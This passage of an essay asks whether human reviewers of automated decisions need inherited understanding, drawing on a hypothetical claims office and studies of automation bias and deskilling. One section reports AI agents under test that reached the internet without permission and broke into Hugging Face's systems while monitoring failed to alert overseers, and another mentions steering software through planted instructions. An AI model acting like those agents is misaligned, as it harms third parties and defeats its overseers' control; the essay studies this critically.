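If nobody can understand everything, an organisation can at least decide who should understand what. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes this for security software that acts on its own. He argues that partial understanding is acceptable when six conditions hold: people state what it covers and assumes; they can inspect the evidence for it; somebody is responsible for it; the organisation records what it still does not know; the people concerned can act on what they understand; and somebody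 updates it when the system changes.

The roles carry over to the claims office without much difficulty.

| Role | What the person needs to understand | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What changed, why, and on what assumptions | The address rule assumes that fraudsters use short-let flats |
| Operator | What the system is doing and how to intervene | Two moves lowered this score, and Carla can hold the refusal |
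| Auditor | What the evidence covers and leaves out | Nobody has tested the score on people leaving refuges |
| Affected person | What happened and how to contest it | Her moves counted against her, and she knows whom to ask |
| Executive | Which unknowns the organisation has accepted | The office expects more exceptions to turn up |

This is the most practical of the four proposals. An office that had written down the assumption about short-let flats would have a reason to reopen the rule the day the city banned them, even if Ana and Ben had left. Dykstra suggests measuring how long an organisation takes to notice that an earlier assumption no longer holds, which is often where the claims office would fail.

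He also explains why dividing understanding between people and software differs from dividing it among people. A colleague who signs off a change can be made to testify about it. Colleagues also work slowly enough for meetings and audits to keep up, and they often admit when they are unsure. Software does none of this unless somebody designs arrangements to make it happen, and an outsider may be able to steer it by planting instructions in the documents it reads.

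But the scheme works only for questions that somebody has assigned. Everyone in the table might do their job properly and the family from the flood might still go unpaid, because no assumption on the list mentions floods. Somebody still has to understand the purpose of the whole rule well enough to notice when a file looks wrong.

### An AI that explains on demand

Suppose the office gives Dov an AI assistant that has read the entire archive. He asks why Ana added the address rule, and within a minute it finds the fraud in the short-let flats and three letters she wrote about it. It also answers his questions about refuges, floods and prisons. His research takes three days instead of the six weeks he would have spent in the archive, which might save the woman's room.

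Learning from the assistant is a serious alternative to learning from Ben. Unlike a filing cabinet, the assistant can answer follow-up questions, so it meets the main demand of those who think cooperative testimony conveys understanding. It can also set Dov practice cases, as Hills would recommend. Yao lists patient tutoring among the ways AI can increase people's agency, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. They also cite an experiment in which people who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well afterwards than people who learned without it, so three days may be optimistic.

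The main objection is that Dov may be unable to check what he hears. If the assistant found no letters, it might tell him, just as fluently but falsely, that Ana added the rule because people often forget to report their income when they move. He could learn this, explain it well and apply it to new cases. He would still not understand why the rule exists, because on Hills's account that requires a true explanation. Dykstra warns that a model's explanation may have little to do with what produced the output, and that the model sounds much the same whether or not it has good grounds.

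How serious this is depends on what Dov can compare the explanation with. If the assistant is explaining Ana's written rules, he can read her letters himself. If the system that scores the claims is a neural network that also explains its own scores, Hardwig's chain of authority leads back to the system Dov was trying to check. A second model built on the same data would hardly help, since it might repeat the mistake. Dov could get better evidence, independent of the system's explanations, by inventing pairs of claims that differ only in why the person moved and seeing whether the scores change.

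Heidari and Mohseni suggest a test that suits this case, which is whether a person can answer for the work without the AI. The office could take the assistant away for a day and give Dov 20 old files that the assistant did not choose. If he decides them well and can defend his decisions, the assistant has done what Ana did for Ben, and a person now understands the work. If he has to ask it about every difficult file, he is in Carla's position, except that he gets more explanation than she does. When the woman from the refuge asks him at a tribunal why the office refused her, he will be able to read out an explanation but not to say whether it is true.

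## Do people who are present without understanding control the outcome?

Carla can't explain the scores she approves, but she might still stop the wrong ones. The third premise of the continuity argument is that someone in her position can approve or halt decisions but cannot settle or revise them. Part of that premise is a claim about how people behave, and researchers have run many experiments on people who review a machine's advice. Few of those researchers had this dispute in mind, so their results need to be sorted by relevance.

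### What would count as control

Here, a reviewer controls the outcome if their review improves it when the system is wrong. Changing outcomes is not enough. An official who reversed every tenth decision at random would have a lot of influence but would do more harm than good.

Suppose the score gives the wrong result in 5% of Carla's 200 daily files, and she catches one error in ten. The system makes ten errors, she corrects one, and nine stand. Suppose she also reverses 1% of the 190 correct results. That adds about two errors, so the office ends the day with 11 wrong decisions, one more than if nobody had reviewed anything. Review reduces the number of errors only if

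e × c > (1 − e) × w

where *e* is the share of results that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong results that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of correct results that she wrongly reverses. At Carla's rate of catching errors, she can't afford to reverse even one correct result a day. If she caught half the errors, she could reverse up to four correct results and still leave the office better off.

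The formula gives all errors equal weight, but the office might not want to. The office could reasonably accept several mistaken payments to avoid refusing one woman who has just left a refuge. The formula also can only be used if somebody knows which results are wrong. Experimenters usually do, because they planted the errors or chose questions with known answers.

### Reviewers before the chatbots

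Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He compared what the policies require of people with research on how people use automated systems, and concluded that most people cannot do it.

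Some reviewers defer too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overrule risk tools that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts these overrides as harmful. That is debatable for the detentions in general, since a judge may be weighing something the tool leaves out, but the racial disparity among defendants with the same score is much harder to defend.

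Green thinks the task itself is flawed, because governments adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This objection is strong when the reviewer and the algorithm are predicting the same thing. It is weaker for the claims office, because a score could be more consistent than any official's judgment and still miss an exception that Ben would notice at once.

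His review does not combine the studies into an overall estimate, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) does so for 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, as Carla does.

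People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium. So an employer who wanted only accuracy would, on average, have done better to use just the person or just the software, whichever was more accurate.

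The average combines two opposite results. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, which used the same interface and pool of participants for both, and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
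|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. If so, Carla's ability to correct the score depends largely on how well she could decide claims without it. This gives the third premise only some support. Being good at recognising birds is different from knowing why a rule exists, and the two tasks differ in more than people's skill at them. The results of the 106 experiments also varied widely, and much of that variation is unexplained.

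### Cognitive surrender

The reviewers in those experiments mostly received a recommendation, sometimes with an explanation. A chatbot also answers questions, so people might use it more critically. In the Wharton School preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

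Participants with access to ChatGPT could consult it as often as they liked and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. The first experiment had 359 participants, and those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

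A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The table gives the share of puzzles participants solved. The last two columns include puzzles where participants could have consulted the chatbot but didn't.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
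|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20% to 42%. But these people also did much better without the chatbot, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points from that baseline, compared with 12 in the other group. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it suggests that the incentives made people more careful in general without making wrong advice less harmful.

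Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. When people in the three experiments consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they took its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and found the correct answer 20% of the time, which counts as catching the error under the definition of control used here. The rest of the time, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. They caught more than one error in three with the bonus and feedback, and about one in 16 with a 30-second limit.

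These results change the older picture in two ways. People missed errors that they could have found with simple arithmetic, even when they had a fluent explanation and could ask questions. But their ability to catch errors varied a good deal with their circumstances, so it is too sweeping to say that people cannot oversee algorithms. It would be a mistake to apply the exact rates to Carla, because the puzzles were designed to mislead and few offices would buy software that was wrong half the time.

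### Time, rarity, effort and trust

Carla has little time, a manager who counts files, and no idea why the address rule exists. Any of these could be the reason if she misses an error. A defender of the authority view will blame the first two, and the experiments give this some support.

Time pressure can make errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates in front of them. In both sessions, they did half of the task under a time limit. The AI improved their estimates overall, but about 7% of the time they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger.

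Researchers often measure such influence as the "weight of advice":

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, they have moved half of the way towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice from others, and in one study of cancer risk, general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and for more under time pressure. The AI's figure had considerable influence even without time pressure, so giving Carla half an hour for each file would probably help but would not solve the problem.

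Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Research reviewed by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who rarely finds an error has little reason to keep looking. At an error rate of 5%, Carla meets a wrong result about once every 48 minutes. If the office made the score more accurate, she would meet fewer wrong results and might catch a smaller share of them. Having more to review makes this worse. A column in The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study of an American technology company where generative AI greatly increased the work that staff had to direct and review, leading to fatigue and weaker decisions.

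The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Each override takes Carla 40 minutes, which is probably a much stronger deterrent than the extra work in the labelling task.

Finally, people trust machines even when they have good reason to doubt them. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Like the distracted safety driver in Tempe, they did not need to understand the software to see what was ahead and prevent the crash. Lack of understanding is therefore not the only reason people fail to control a system, and in some settings it may not be the main one.

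### Experiments that vary understanding

To test the authority view against the continuity view, researchers would have to change what reviewers understand while keeping their time, workload and rewards the same. Studies of explanations, training and expertise come closest to doing this.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In one experiment, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

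This may be weaker evidence than it first appears against the view that reviewers need understanding, because showing people an explanation does not mean they understand it. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on human-resources managers who used software that recommends job candidates. Explanations of the system's criteria, and of what would have changed its result, either had no effect on the managers' understanding or reduced it, particularly among those who knew less about AI. The managers who knew most about AI were overconfident. Many experiments on explanations may therefore have left people's understanding unchanged.

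*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises evidence suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that mentioned the address rule would therefore help Ben more than Carla, who could only confirm that the claimant had moved twice.

Green reports that training can reduce some automation bias, but that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Military education may work better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets, who had studied warfare and the uses of AI, were better at trusting the algorithm to the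 right degree.

This is encouraging, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point. Cadets may be more motivated than the public to identify a target correctly, since they expect to do this work for real. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

A study of intelligence analysts comes closer to testing knowledge itself. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) explains that training people to spot AI-made images often makes them suspicious of real ones too. In the terms used for Carla, people trained this way catch more errors but also reverse more correct results. In this study, however, brief lessons from an expert on the typical flaws of AI-made images improved the analysts' accuracy on the real images. But the analysts were judging pictures and had no AI recommendation to resist.

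Expertise seems to help, but experts usually have other advantages. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three other studies that did the same found much weaker bias than the rest. Several of the remaining studies used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The experts understood more but also had more reason to care, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but this was a correlation among 28 people.

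Experts tend to discount advice even when it is better than their own judgment, while novices tend to follow bad advice, according to the research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). So an experienced official might catch more of the score's errors than Carla does and still fail the test of control by reversing too many correct results.

This evidence supports a weaker premise than the continuity view needs. People with the right to overrule a system often have little control over its errors, though those who are good at the task itself tend to have more. But none of these studies tests whether it helps to know why a rule exists, or to have learned the reason from someone who already knew it. The reviewers also had no chance to revise the system, so the premise's claim about revision is supported only by argument.

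An office could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning new officials to spend a week with Ben, a week with Ana's papers, or a week in ordinary induction. All three groups would then review the same files under the same quota, including some planted errors like the refusal of the woman from the refuge. If Ben's pupils corrected the most errors without reversing more correct results than the others, that would be direct evidence for the continuity view. If the group that read the papers did equally well, that would show that understanding matters regardless of whether it comes from a person or from documents. If all three groups missed most of the errors, the office should first check whether the quota was the cause.

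### Reviewers who did catch errors

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Staff see the prediction when they decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Green, who is otherwise pessimistic, cites an evaluation that found staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Supervisors have full discretion over these decisions. The county has also trained its staff and required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. It is unclear which of these arrangements helped, if any did, but the staff were doing their own jobs and had more at stake than volunteers in an experiment.

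*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier practice. The judges clearly exercised their own discretion, but that alone was not enough to correct the tool. Green lists the Kentucky study among his evidence that overrides often lead to more detention.

Pilots are a more hopeful example. Airlines have had decades and several disasters to learn how people and automation fail together, and The Straits Times column credits them with training pilots in how each mode of automation works and can go wrong. But a pilot also knows what the flight is for, so this example does not show that knowing a system's limits would be enough for Carla.

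Green and *Trusting the Tool* both report that, in experiments, people rely less on wrong advice if they must make their own decision before they see the AI's. Carla could read each file and write down "pay" or "refuse" before the score appears. This would expose disagreements that she now never notices. But it helps only if her first decision is reasonably reliable, and at 2.4 minutes a file, without knowing the criteria, she might disagree with the score on the wrong files.

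### The review of targets in Gaza

In April 2024, the online magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets for bombing. Their report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the check was often little more than confirming that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

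The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues accept that Israel used Lavender to generate recommendations, but think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the army's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement.

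If the officers' account is right, the reviewers had the authority to reject a target but almost no time to find a reason. Their failure would be weak evidence about whether control requires understanding, because even someone who knew exactly how the system worked could do little in 20 seconds. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision came earlier, when commanders chose how much doubt to accept. An analyst could follow every step of such a procedure and still let errors through at the accepted rate. The authorship view describes that situation better than either rival view, because control would lie mainly with whoever set the threshold.

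### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had started the tests and had authority over the agents throughout, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not know what the agents were doing.

Parts of OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders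 who handled it did not know how significant the earlier observations were, and the tests later resumed.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

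The on-call staff in June are the closest real counterpart to Carla in this case. They were present, had an alert in front of them, and decided to let the evaluation continue. They presumably knew far more about AI than she knows about fraud, so general expertise did not make up for what they failed to see in this alert. Once OpenAI's staff began to grasp what was happening on 19 July, they started to stop the tests. Their authority became useful when they understood what to use it for, but this was about a week too late for Hugging Face.

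This supports the claim that authority without understanding gives people little control, but it does not support the demand for inherited understanding. The monitoring had also failed, and even an expert who knew everything about the agents' design would have needed to be told what they were doing. Some people at the company already knew part of this in May. The people who could have stopped the tests needed to hear it from those colleagues in time, and a newcomer could have acted on it as well as a veteran.

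## Does understanding survive when people stop practising?

After ten years of only confirming scores, Ben may have forgotten much of what he learned from Ana, and the officials who join after him may never learn it. Once nobody in the office understands the criteria, somebody like Dov may not be able to work them out again. Hardly anyone has studied this in a benefits office, but there is evidence from hospitals, programming and the manufacture of nuclear weapons.

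### What operators lose by watching

Engineers automate a plant partly because its operators are slow and make mistakes, but still rely on them to step in when the automation fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, argued that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to step in.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new target level with a few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so a person who has only watched the controls for years may handle them like a novice. That person also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work.

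Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She held that people come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, so they retain little from a classroom course without practical exercises. Watching the process is not a substitute for this practice, because even highly motivated people cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

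The problem doesn't show in the first generation of operators. Former manual operators ran the automated plants of Bainbridge's day, and she reported a concern that the plants relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Ben is like those former manual operators, and Carla belongs to the next generation.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that wasn't possible. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She knew of one plant where operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present, which gave the operators a way to keep their skills.

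Her paper is mostly argument, and it doesn't measure how quickly understanding fades. Some of what Ben knows should also last longer than a feel for the controls. He is unlikely to forget that Ana added the rule after a fraud in short-let flats, but more likely to lose the ability to recognise from a two-minute look at a file that a family who moved because of a flood is another exception.

### Doctors with and without the software

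Colonoscopy offers a way to test whether experts lose skills they stop practising. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen as she looks. A common measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall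 of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The software may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, which did not fall significantly. That criticism is only half convincing, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did stay the same.

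The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what they had been looking for since the 1990s. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off, which would be a change in attention more than in knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill in this way.

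A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a rougher measure than confirmed adenomas.

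| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they don't seem to have gained or lost skill from using it. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

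Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests why their results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any harm may wear off once people stop relying on the software. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) complicates this explanation. It describes a centre that installed the software in half of its examination rooms and saw no decline in detection in the other rooms over three years. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve anyway over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

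Together, these studies give little reason to think that AI quickly destroys an expert's skill when she still does most of the work herself. Even with the software on, a doctor guides the camera and watches the screen throughout. If Ben only confirms scores, he gets much less practice than these doctors do. The studies measure whether doctors notice growths, not whether they understand the reasons for a rule.

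### Learning with AI help

Newcomers have no old skill to fall back on. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library none of them knew. About half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it.

Shen and Tamkin report in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) that the programmers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI programmer. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

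Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Programmers who asked it to explain things tended to score at least 65%, while those who left the coding or debugging to it mostly scored below 40%. But only a handful of people used it in each way, and they chose how to use it, so the more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more. The quiz also came right after a single short session, so it doesn't measure what anyone would have known after six months in a job.

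Other experiments had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, about half of them with AI help at first. After the help stopped, that half solved 76% of the last three problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 89%. The AI-assisted group also skipped more problems, so some of them may have lost patience rather than ability. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) links weaker progress on logic puzzles to AI help that replaced people's own reasoning. Participants chose when to ask for help, though, and those who were struggling may have asked more often.

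*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which earlier use of AI did no detectable harm to people's later work without it, and slightly improved the work of less educated participants. The follow-up was immediate and did not test the same skills on a new task, so it shows that some of the benefit carried over but not that anyone learned anything lasting.

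The most encouraging result again comes from colonoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it. Each then did 1,000 examinations unaided. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The difference is statistically significant across the 6,000 patients, but with only three doctors in each group, it could reflect differences between the individual doctors rather than their training.

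If the result is real, it fits Bainbridge's account of learning. The trainees still had to search the bowel, and the software alerted them to things they might have missed, so they got practice and immediate feedback. A programmer who pastes in finished code gets neither. Carla is in the same position, because she sees the score before she has thought about the file and nobody tells her later whether the score was right.

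Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of learning is taking place. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that institutions can observe people using existing skills much more easily than they can observe new ones forming. It does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning at scale. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Song Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not prevent AI use. Two programmers can submit equally good code there even if only one of them could have written it without AI. The results are consistent with supervised contests, which ban AI, letting through people who use it to practise more and keeping out those who use it instead of practising. An office would need a similar test, because the number of files an official confirms does not show what she has learned.

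People may also write more down when they work with AI. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026). Some described learning new skills from AI, and some had begun to write down unwritten knowledge so that the AI could follow their standards. These are self-reports of what they learned. But if Ana had needed to instruct an AI system, she might have written down the exception for refuges.

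### Fewer learners in each generation

Small losses can add up as people replace one another. Kai Yao, who writes about losing the capacity to question delegated work, argues that each successful delegation can remove another chance to learn how to supervise the next. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which a skill can decline this way even though everyone tries to learn it.

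Henrich wanted to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had a smaller range of tools than people on the Australian mainland, from which the rising sea had cut them off some 10,000 years earlier. In his model, every learner copies the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or ingenuity, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger group is likelier to contain an exceptional learner. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

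−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, β is how widely the learners' results spread, and N is the number of learners. The constant 0.577 comes from the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich assumed for the results.

Suppose α is five times β. Average skill then rises only if 0.577 + ln N exceeds 5, which requires more than about 83 learners. If a national benefits service has 300 officials learning to decide claims, their average skill rises by 1.28β each generation. If automation reduces them to 60, average skill falls by 0.33β each generation. Even if the 60 are as able and hard-working as the 300, they are less likely to include somebody who surpasses the teacher.

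The result depends heavily on how well people copy. If newcomers get less practice, so that α rises to six times β, the service needs 227 learners to keep its skill. If good records and teaching bring α down to four times β, it needs only 31. An office that cannot afford more trainees might do nearly as well by properly teaching the ones it has.

This illustrates a mechanism but does not measure the effect of AI. Nobody appears to have estimated α or β for benefits officials. A new official also usually learns from a nearby colleague rather than from the best official in the country.

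Archaeologists also dispute whether the model explains the cases it was built for. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size is a poor explanation for past changes in tool complexity, and that the evidence for the link is weak. The anthropologist Dwight Read had already suggested that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the risks of their environment, so the Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. However, a study of Pacific island societies found more kinds of fishing tools where populations were larger. The safest conclusion is that having fewer learners can put a skill at risk, but population size alone will not predict whether people lose it.

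### Building a bomb from a description

Even if people lose a skill, their successors may be able to recover it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at Edinburgh, considered in 1995 whether this was true of designing nuclear weapons. The designers they interviewed at the American laboratories of Los Alamos and Livermore said the work depended on judgment acquired over years of designing and testing, which no textbook or computer program could fully replace. Such knowledge, which people can use but cannot completely write down, is called tacit knowledge.

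MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, although people often say this is impossible. If a whole generation stopped designing bombs, their successors would have to reinvent much of the work, because instructions alone would not be enough.

The history of the early atomic bombs partly supports this. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it did not test its own bomb until August 1949, four years after it began an all-out effort. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

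These dates show that a good description did not make the work quick, but they do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Both countries still succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim that reinvention would be impossible. A later team would know that a bomb could work, which the first team did not, and would have much better computers. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore supports the view that a break is hard to recover from, and counts against Naur's claim that reviving lost understanding from documents is strictly impossible.

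### The material called Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons programme later lost some of its own knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. About ten years later, the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The agency had to build a new production facility, and its first attempts to make usable material failed. By the time it succeeded in 2008, it had spent $69 million on the problem, and the refurbished warheads were at least a year late.

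According to an account published by Los Alamos, the team eventually traced the trouble to a missing impurity that the final product needed. Modern suppliers cleaned one of the ingredients more thoroughly than the old ones had, which removed the substance that produced the impurity. The original workers had made good material for years without knowing that their process relied on this substance.

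This is a problem for the continuity view. Even if the original workers had taught their successors everything they knew, without a break, the successors would still have been puzzled when the suppliers changed their cleaning method, because nobody could have taught them about the impurity. The people who recovered the process were in Dov's position, and they came to understand it better than its inventors had. An experienced worker might still have saved them time, for instance by recognising a bad batch sooner.

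To recover the process, the team relied on documents, but also on money, trained chemists, modern instruments, and a standard that the finished material had to meet. When a batch failed, they knew they did not yet understand the process.

### What makes a break fatal, costly or harmless

Fogbank and the early bombs suggest that people can usually recover lost understanding, though with difficulty. But we tend to hear about the losses that somebody noticed and could repair. If everyone in an office forgets what a rule is for and never notices, the loss will go unrecorded. The Inca khipus, which scholars still cannot fully read, show that a loss can last for centuries.

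Some breaks in understanding are harmless because nobody needs the knowledge any more. Kai Yao mentions logarithm tables, which most people have stopped using without losing any control over their lives. If the claims office drops the address rule after the city bans short lets, its new officials do not need to know about Ana's fraud.

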